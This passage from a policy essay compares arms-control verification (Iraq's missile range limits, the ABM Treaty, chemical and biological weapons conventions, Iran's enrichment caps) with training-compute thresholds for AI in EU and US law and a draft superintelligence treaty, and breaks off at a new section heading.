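Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass after the fuel is burned. A warhead adds the same amount to both masses, but it is a larger share of m₁, so a missile without one has a higher m₀/m₁ and flies faster. Range grows with the square of speed, so the missile that flew 183 km would have flown 150 km if it had been about a tenth slower.

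Outside experts took the argument seriously. Aaron Karp, a missile specialist at Old Dominion University, told the newspaper, "They have a point." Mizin, a Russian who had served three tours as an inspector in Iraq, said that range also depends on the launch and the flight profile. The Washington Institute, a think tank, cites a 1999 estimate by the missile analyst Schmucker that an improved version of the older, narrower Al Samoud would fly 230 km with its full 300 kg payload and 300 km with 200 kg.

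The 150 km limit could not be applied until someone specified what the missile was carrying, whether its engine burned until the fuel ran out, what trajectory it followed and in what atmospheric conditions. They also had to specify whether the limit applied to a missile in service, a test flight or a theoretical drawing. UNMOVIC concluded in its Compendium that Resolution 687 had specified none of this and had left it to experts to interpret.

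The monitoring plan that the Council approved in Resolution 715, also in 1991, covered any delivery system capable of more than 150 km "regardless of payload" (UNMOVIC, 2005). Under that wording, a missile that exceeds the limit only when carrying almost no payload still exceeds it, so Iraq's point about warheads was a poor legal defence even though the physics was reasonable.

An earlier missile, the G-1, set a precedent on fuel. Iraq had said that it kept within the range limit when it carried a 450 kg warhead and a reduced fuel load. But Iraq admitted that it had never installed the smaller tanks meant to limit the range, and UNSCOM judged the missile "inherently capable" of banned ranges. UNSCOM based this judgment on what the hardware could do, regardless of what Iraq promised about its use.

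UNMOVIC asked missile experts from six countries to assess Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile on 10 and 11 February 2003. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that the experts had used Iraq's own data and concluded unanimously that both declared variants could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) used the older phrase, describing all variants as "inherently capable" of exceeding that range.

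In the same two days, the panel also looked at the solid-fuelled Al Fatah missile. Iraq gave its range as 144 km, but it had flown 161 km in a test. The experts asked for better data, and UNMOVIC had still not reached a verdict when the inspectors left in March. If one flight past 150 km had been enough to ban a missile, both missiles would have failed. The Al Samoud 2 failed because the experts calculated that its design could exceed that distance, and they couldn't yet make that calculation for the Al Fatah.

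In addition to the range limit, a 1994 directive from the head of UNSCOM had required Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fuelled missile below 600 mm, and a 1997 letter had prohibited SA-2 engines in ballistic missiles. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, the reason for the diameter rule was that inspectors had judged that Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on a missile narrower than 600 mm, and the warhead design Iraq was working on before 1991 needed 800 mm.

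Iraq had an innocent explanation for the wider body. One of its engineers told inspectors that the new proportions made the missile more stable, and NTI, another Washington research group, gives stability as the reason for an earlier attempt to widen it. But a 760 mm body holds 2.3 times as much propellant as a 500 mm one. According to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), it also had room for two engines side by side, although inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was trying this. An inspector can check a diameter with a tape measure, without assuming anything about payload or weather. But an engineer who widens the missile past the limit breaks the rule whether the aim is to make it steadier or to carry a bomb.

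UNMOVIC's monitoring rules similarly limited the mixers used for solid propellant to a capacity of 210 litres. Iraq complied by mixing the fuel for each Al Fatah motor in five batches, but it struggled to make motors of reliable quality this way. The limit slowed motor production as intended, though UNMOVIC attributed the difficulty mostly to the inconsistent quality of the raw materials.

On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2 system and to begin by 1 March. Diplomats told Dawn (*Iraq may lose Al Samoud II*, 2003) that this would pose a serious dilemma for Iraq. The Iraqi government was expecting an invasion, but it started the destruction on the last permitted day. According to the Arms Control Association, the order covered 76 missiles, 118 warheads and 9 launchers, and 72 missiles and 47 warheads had been destroyed by the time the inspectors left. The IAEA (2003)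 reported that the team also erased the software for calculating launches from a command vehicle. In a speech of 7 March, reproduced on the website Al-Bab, Blix called the destruction "a substantial measure of disarmament", the first since the mid-1990s.

The threat of war explains part of that speed, though nobody can say how much. But the anthrax dispute made little progress under the same threat. France, Germany and China opposed the war that the United States and Britain were about to start, but experts from all five countries agreed about the missile. They had design data to work from and did not have to agree on what Iraq intended.

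UNMOVIC itself was less favorable about the 150 km rule, writing under the heading "Know what you want" that range, without any other technical requirements, was an insufficient basis for inspection.

### Judging a defence by its tests

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up almost all defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each side feared that a good defence would push the other to build more missiles. The treaty did not restrict defences against aircraft, which created a dual-use problem. An anti-aircraft missile and its radar do much the same job as a missile defence, but against slower and lower targets, so either side could have built a banned missile defence and called it air defence.

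Article VI forbade the parties to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode". The ban on tests was easier to check, because each side could follow the other's missile tests with its own satellites, ships and radars, while a government could hide a capability in the performance of a radar or an interceptor.

The ABM Treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", so the American delegation stated its own interpretation in April 1972. The United States would count an interceptor as tested in that mode if, for example, a party fired it at a target that flew like a strategic missile. It would count a radar if it took measurements on such a target during re-entry, unless the radar was used for range safety or instrumentation.

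The exception soon became relevant when, in 1973 and 1974, the United States observed what looked like the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, tracking strategic missiles in flight. The radar might have been gathering instrumentation data, which the United States understood the treaty to allow. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's commission for such questions, and the activity stopped. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a fuller definition, which they kept confidential.

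In the 1990s the phrase came under strain again. Iraq's Scud attacks during the 1991 war had made the United States want defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre missile defences. Such systems fell between the permitted air defences and the restricted missile defences. American negotiators proposed to separate them by the speed of the targets used in tests. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor itself. The demarcation agreements, signed in September 1997 by the two countries with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, combined the ideas:

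- An interceptor with a top speed of 3 km per second or less was permitted, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km.
- Faster interceptors had to observe the same limits on test targets, but the parties did not agree that such systems complied with the treaty. Each government would judge its own.
- Theatre defences could not use interceptors based in space.

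The two target limits, on speed and range, are nearly equivalent, because a missile needs a speed of roughly 5 km per second to travel 3,500 km. Travelling 10,000 km takes about 7 km per second. The negotiators had set the limit in the gap between theatre and intercontinental missiles, where few weapons of either kind would be close to it.

The rules did not settle what a system could do beyond its tests. Critics with a physics background argued that an interceptor tested only against slow targets could still threaten some strategic missiles, particularly if satellites or distant radars supplied the targets' positions. Republicans in the US Senate made the opposite complaint, objecting to limits on theatre defences that the 1972 treaty had never mentioned. The rule for the faster interceptors also constrained very little, since the party building the system decided whether it was legal.

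A limit on demonstrated capability works when an untested system is of little use to its owner. This is mostly true of missile defence, because few generals would rely on an interceptor that had never hit a realistic target. The UN inspectors in Iraq applied a stricter test and judged the missile by what its design could do. They needed Iraq's own design data to do this, and neither superpower would have handed over equivalent data.

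The 1997 numbers were never applied as law. Russia ratified the agreements in 2000, but President Clinton never submitted them to the Senate. In December 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it ended six months later. The US government wanted the defences the treaty restricted, and no definition of a test could have changed that.

### Chemical weapons: an open purpose and closed lists

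The Chemical Weapons Convention starts with a purpose test. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion.

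The condition about quantities is important because inspectors can use the amount of a chemical as evidence of what it is for. Doctors have treated cancer with a nitrogen mustard, a close relative of the blistering agent. A hospital with a few grams of it has an obvious explanation, while an army depot with ten tonnes does not.

The criterion needs no list of forbidden substances, so it also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote it. But inspectors can't tell from it where to start, because the chemical industry handles toxic substances every day, nearly all for lawful purposes. The Convention therefore adds three lists, or schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) go.

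| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that a site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard | Any amount, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard | 1 tonne for precursors, 100 kg or 1 kg for a few toxic chemicals |
| Schedule 3: large peaceful use | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes |
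| Unlisted organic chemicals | Much of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. For the other categories, the amounts are mostly thresholds for declaration and possible inspection, and exceeding them is legal. The thresholds are higher for chemicals with more ordinary trade. Phosphorus trichloride, for instance, is used in pesticides and flame retardants but is also, as UNMOVIC noted of the plant Iraq installed, a crucial precursor for nerve agents. If governments had to declare every kilogram of it, inspectors would receive more declarations than they could handle.

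The annex that contains the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That sentence links the two halves. A small amount of a listed chemical may need no declaration and still be a weapon if its owner means to use it as one, and the same goes for a chemical on no list at all. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule, but OPCW investigators concluded that attackers in Syria had used it as a weapon, and this broke the Convention regardless of the lists. The same was true of the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned five people in England in 2018, when the schedules did not yet include it. (Member states later added agents of that family.)

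The lists in turn make the purpose test easier to enforce. With the purpose test alone, a government suspected of breaking the Convention could always claim a peaceful purpose, and inspectors would have no declared figures to compare with what they saw. The lists let inspectors ask a factory that reports 40 tonnes but has storage tanks for 400 to explain the difference before anyone asks about its intentions.

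UNMOVIC's experience in Iraq shows how an owner can get around a size threshold. Iraq produced militarily significant quantities of chemical agents with batteries of small pilot-scale units, so inspectors who looked only for industrial-scale plants would have missed this production. The schedules count what a site produces rather than the size of its equipment, but several small sites could each stay under the declaration amounts. Production for weapons would still be illegal, but the sites would avoid routine inspections, and inspectors would depend on a tip-off or another state's formal challenge.

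Purposes can also be disputed. UNMOVIC admitted that inspectors in Iraq had paid too little attention to the tear gas CS because it was uncertain whether a riot-control agent counted as a chemical weapon, even though Iraq declared that it had delivered CS by artillery and aircraft. The Convention settles that case, since it allows CS for policing but forbids it as a method of warfare. A 2002 case in Moscow was harder to classify. That October, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful opioids into a theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Member states disagreed about whether this was law enforcement until 2021, when a majority voted that using such aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement.

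### Biological weapons: a purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost the same criterion. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. But the Convention has no schedules, no declaration thresholds and no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

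The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention, joined it, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No international team had the right to visit the site. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

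From 1995 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and its biodefence work. The first objection has some force, because quantity is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme in biology than in chemistry. A small sample is enough to regrow a stock, and the fermenters used to grow it also make vaccines. A declaration threshold of one tonne is therefore of little use for anthrax bacteria, though it is useful for thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor.

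The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't, but chemicals are also easier to count, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The OPCW did not prevent Syria, which joined in 2013, from keeping part of its programme, but it could find gaps in Syria's declaration and publish them year after year. That wasn't possible after Sverdlovsk, because there was no declaration to check.

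### Layered limits on Iran's uranium

Uranium enrichment is dual-use in an unusually pure form. Centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same machines that produce reactor fuel at 3 to 5% can produce bomb material at around 90% if they keep going. Nothing about a single centrifuge reveals which of these its owner wants. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers therefore limited how fast Iran could get from one to the other. In simplified form, the time needed for a first bomb's worth of material is

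time = (enrichment work needed − work already done on the stock) ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited each factor that Iran could change to shorten the time it needed to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, in the chemical form that centrifuges use. It could run up to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its main plant. American officials calculated that these limits lengthened the time from two or three months to about a year. A single limit would not have achieved this, because Iran could have made up for having fewer centrifuges by building a larger stock, or the reverse.

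IAEA inspectors could weigh the stock, sample the gas and count the centrifuges. Iran's heavy water exceeded 130 tonnes twice in 2016, by 0.9 tonnes and then by 0.1, and the agency reported it both times. The wording was still open to dispute, because the agreement described 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, and Iranian officials said that an estimate was not a cap.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit within about a week of each other, and the IAEA confirmed each breach almost at once. The limits made the breaches obvious to everyone, but by then Iran had little reason to comply.

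### What AI shares with missiles, chemicals and centrifuges

The inspectors in these cases could mostly measure a physical quantity, such as kilometres, tonnes or the percentage of an isotope. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, which is an input. Because capability itself has no such quantity, AI inspectors would have to judge how dangerous something is, not just whether it is present, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn. They claim only that "some" past procedures avoided such judgements, and they are right to be cautious, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion is a judgement about purpose. The Convention spares its inspectors most of that judgement by having them compare declared amounts of listed chemicals with what is in the tanks.

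It is hard to see how quantity could indicate the purpose of an AI capability as it does for chemical weapons. No peaceful purpose requires ten tonnes of mustard gas, but a company that wants to fix software flaws could use any level of skill at finding them. A purpose test for AI would therefore have to look at users and safeguards rather than at whether the capability exceeds what peaceful uses need.

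An agreed test is easier to imagine, and a model can be tested far more often than a missile. Iraq flew the Al Samoud 2 only 23 times, whereas an evaluator can easily put the same question to a model thousands of times. But the test conditions have to be settled for a model, just as they did for the missile. The tester's elicitation effort corresponds to the missile's payload, and a rule could apply "regardless" of that effort, as the monitoring plan did with payload. However, the missile panel could work from a design. Evaluators have no equivalent for a model, so they can learn what more elicitation would bring out only by trying it.

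The ABM Treaty's approach of restricting tests also fits AI badly. Other countries can detect a missile test, and the owner can't rely on a missile it hasn't tested. A developer can test a model on servers indoors, and satellite images won't show what those servers are running. The developer can also release a model without testing it for a particular ability and leave users to discover it, so a ban on tests would mainly penalize developers who check what their models can do.

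Verification is also easier when there are few objects to track. Iraq had 76 missiles, and inspectors tagged them before watching their destruction. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. A trained model is a file, so destroying one copy in front of witnesses does not show that the others are gone. The large computing clusters that train the most advanced models are more like the missile factory, since they are few, expensive and hard to move.

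Requirements for general-purpose AI could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses crude quantity thresholds to decide where inspectors should look and a broader test of purpose to decide what is forbidden. A training compute threshold could serve the same role as the convention's 30-tonne threshold for phosphorus trichloride, as long as it isn't treated as a definition of danger.

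## Training compute as a measurable substitute for capability

Developers and regulators measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Laws in the European Union, California and New York use a compute threshold to pick out the models they cover, and a draft treaty would ban training above a set amount of compute.

Most people who propose compute thresholds would rather limit capabilities directly. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why a MIRI team used compute instead in its draft treaty. Testing a finished model may reveal that it is dangerous too late to contain it, whereas a developer that estimates its compute before training is unlikely to cross a threshold by accident. The developer can count the compute again after training, and outsiders can look for the thousands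 of specialized chips that the largest training runs need. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects developers with a lot of money.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act, use training compute because the Commission did not think it feasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present.

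### Counting the operations

For language models of the usual design, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

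Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The calculation includes only active parameters because many recent models consist of parts and use only a few of them for each token. At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, this model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

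C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 of them would train the example model in 66 days. An inspector with access to the data centre's records could compare the two estimates. If the developer reports training on 15 trillion tokens but the chips ran at that rate for five months, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy.

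Neither method is exact, and the Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This is a minor problem because it affects only models close to the threshold. Deciding which operations to count is a bigger problem.

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best 10, generating the answers uses 200 units of compute and training uses 60. Applying 6ND to only the 10 answers would miss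 about three quarters of the total. Modern training methods rely heavily on this kind of generation and selection, which makes the 6ND formula less reliable than it was for earlier models.

The Commission's compute count excludes tests that only measure the model, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Another developer or regulator could reasonably count differently, so a figure of 10^25 FLOP is ambiguous unless the counting rules are stated, as the 150 km missile limit was without a specified payload.

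### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities" and so systemic risk |
| California and New York | 10^26 | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
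| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10^24 | A ban on training |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Both define a frontier model partly by its training compute, so neither covers a developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable that model is.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It may then argue that its model is an exception, for instance by submitting benchmark results.

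A developer seeking an exemption for a model that meets the 10^25 threshold bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides whether to grant it. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption, because the model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to manage. The extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission is deciding. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

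The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps developers work out whether their model is general-purpose. The Commission based it on eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's recital. A threshold of one billion parameters would classify some of them differently. One has 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the compute threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and puts it below.

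The Commission treats this figure only as an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 can be general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of tasks. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the Commission raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after its preliminary version. The Commission says it removed some research models from its reference examples because they were not typical of what the Act should cover.

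The guidelines also cover companies that modify another company's model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses do this and should not face every obligation after a small change. The Commission therefore considers the modifier the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the cut-off is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold for a model trained from scratch, without counting as the provider of a new model.

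If the modifier does not know the original training compute of a systemic-risk model and cannot estimate it, the cut-off drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission admits that few modifications reach even these levels today, and its *General FAQ* presents the rule as a way to leave most developers free to build on existing models. The rule is a weak guide to danger because it measures the compute used for a change rather than the change's effect, and someone can strip a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of its original compute.

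CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on legal grounds to using compute thresholds at all. Lawmakers first built the AI Act around what a system is for, regardless of the technology inside it. They added the compute thresholds during the negotiations, after ChatGPT and similar models appeared. CERRE considers such one-dimensional thresholds a marked shift away from technology-neutral law. The practical worry is that a rule tied to one way of building AI goes out of date when developers find another.

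### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 makes much stricter use of compute. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. Other states would join or face pressure to do so, starting with diplomacy and sanctions.

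The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need advance approval and would have to accept monitoring, and the authorities could pause the training. Below 10^22 FLOP, the scale of training would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, so that developers could not keep improving existing models indefinitely. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, including those above the limit. The draft also invites exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

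The ban would start well below the frontier. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models it describes as near-frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The example model's training compute would be 36 times the limit.

MIRI does not claim to have found the point at which training becomes dangerous. It writes that "nobody knows" how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict how a model's error in guessing the next token falls as compute rises, but no one can reliably translate that error into abilities that matter in the world. These predictions also depend on training methods and data quality staying fixed, and both have been improving fast.

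MIRI therefore argues for 10^24 on grounds of caution. It cites developers' admissions that they could not rule out their models helping with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected any such treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and the same amount of compute to produce a more capable model by then.

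MIRI also had reasons to set the thresholds higher. It set the lower one at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake. Higher limits would also make inspection easier, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 1,000. The treaty would confine groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters that small.

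MIRI has little basis for the exact figure of 10^24 FLOP. The 1997 missile-defence limits fell in a gap between two known kinds of target, but MIRI knows of no such gap in training compute. A government that worried less about superintelligence, or more about losing useful models, could read the same evidence and propose 10^26 FLOP. MIRI says that it is not attached to its figures and that negotiators should deliberate much more about them. It also calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins.

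### Why the same ability gets cheaper

A compute threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Scher later argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) that it could fall far faster. The two rates have very different consequences for the example model.

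| Time since the original model | FLOP for the same ability, falling 3 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| After one year | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^23 |
| After two years | 4 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate, after about 14 months a developer could match the example model while staying below the EU's 10^25 threshold. At the faster rate, this would take less than four months, and after two years matching the model would require about as much compute as the smallest training run that the draft treaty would monitor.

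The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well language models predict text during their main training. Scher looked at how much less training compute later models need to match a benchmark score that an earlier model had already reached. Scher's measure includes gains from better data, better post-training and imitation of stronger models, and it seems more relevant to a rule about a known dangerous ability. But it may overstate the change, because a developer can tune a small model to do well on popular benchmarks without giving it all of the larger model's abilities. This evidence is too weak to justify writing 60 into a treaty, but a drafter who assumed three could still be badly wrong.

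An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and another such invention might come with little warning.

Training compute doesn't always rank models correctly by capability, even when they come from one company a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had apparently found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns than another very large main training run. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected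 the reversal to be temporary, and OpenAI does not publish its compute figures, so this case is a reason for caution when comparing individual models rather than proof that more compute no longer generally produces more capable models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent", creates a larger gap. The student acquires much of the parent's ability with far less compute, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, kept it in-house and sold a student that took 5 × 10^24, the student would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering students of frontier models if the student's compute cost more than five million dollars.

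Training thresholds also don't count the compute that users spend after training. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have more time. The example model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so ten million tokens of reasoning about one problem would take 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. That reasoning could make a real difference to what the model achieves. Scher and colleagues see such models as an early sign that ability may come to depend less on large training runs, in which case their treaty would work less well the longer governments waited.

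### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

France and Germany have asked for a higher EU threshold, although all this might seem to favour a lower one. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that they wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

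The two positions concern different targets, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a rule targets a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, its compute threshold has to fall as models need less compute to reach that ability. The threshold has to rise with companies' spending on training if the rule targets the most advanced models of the day, as the AI Act does. The Commission states that the level of "high-impact capabilities" is not fixed and will move as capabilities increase.

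Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense for a regulator with limited staff who wants to study the newest models first. But a model does not become safer when a rival overtakes it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the example model would no longer trigger the presumption, even though its abilities would be unchanged. A legislator who wants to cover both the newest models and fixed dangers needs two rules. A rising compute threshold suits only the rule for the newest models, and the rule for fixed dangers probably needs to test the ability itself.

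The Commission seems to have prioritized reviewing the compute threshold over working on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note that MLex had seen, lists the review among the year's priorities and work on the criteria among the matters to put off. The Commission would use those criteria to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

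### Compute as a filter and as a ban

Much of this criticism loses force if compute is used only as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* and advise against using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. A filter can measure danger imprecisely as long as it is easy to apply and includes most of the models worth examining, because a later evaluation can correct its mistakes.

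The EU's system roughly follows this advice. Developers of harmless models can ask for an exemption, but the system corrects less well for dangerous models that the filter misses. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone first has to notice what the model can do. The Act requires developers to evaluate a model for systemic risks only if it already counts as a systemic-risk model. A small distilled model might therefore escape designation because nobody was required to produce the evidence.

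So the filter argument holds as long as large training runs remain the usual route to new dangerous abilities. The first model to gain such an ability will then probably be above the threshold, and evaluators will learn from it what to look for in smaller models. Compute still works as a filter when the amount needed for a given ability falls, but regulators have less time between the first warning and the arrival of smaller models with the same ability. An ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP would be available at 10^24 FLOP in just over four years at the threefold rate, or in about 14 months at the sixtyfold rate.

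This defence does not work for a ban, because no closer evaluation follows. Under the draft treaty, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is illegal unless an exception covers it, even if it would have been harmless, while one trained with 9 × 10^23 needs only approval and monitoring of its training. The threshold therefore has to be right by itself or low enough to leave a wide margin. MIRI chose a low threshold, but progress before the treaty takes effect would use up part of the margin. After two years at the threefold rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is in the range of the open models that MIRI names. At the sixtyfold rate, it would match 3.6 × 10^27, far beyond California's threshold, although nobody knows whether the gains that let small models catch up with old ones would also let a small model reach that level.

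Scher and colleagues accept that a limit on compute alone would not last, so their treaty also restricts research. If nobody develops better methods, the relation between compute and capability stays roughly fixed, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP continues to correspond to about the same level of capability. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list, on the assumption that a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The reasoning is sound, and restricting research makes the compute limit much more likely to hold than it would be if research were open.

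But the treaty then depends on a second rule that is much harder to state precisely, a ban on research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want this ban to be as narrow as possible so that work on useful specialized systems can continue, but better training methods often work for many kinds of model. An inspector who reads a paper on training medical-imaging models with half the compute would have to decide whether the same method could bring superintelligence closer, and the limit of 10^24 FLOP would not help with that decision.

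## Capability thresholds and red lines stated in words

A compute threshold can identify models for closer study, but evaluators then need to know which abilities to look for and how much of each is too much. So far, developers have answered most of these questions themselves, mostly in words. Twelve companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul have published policies on catastrophic risk, and laws in California and the EU now refer to these policies. Most of the policies set capability thresholds and describe safeguards for models that reach them.

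### The wording for weapons, hacking and automated research

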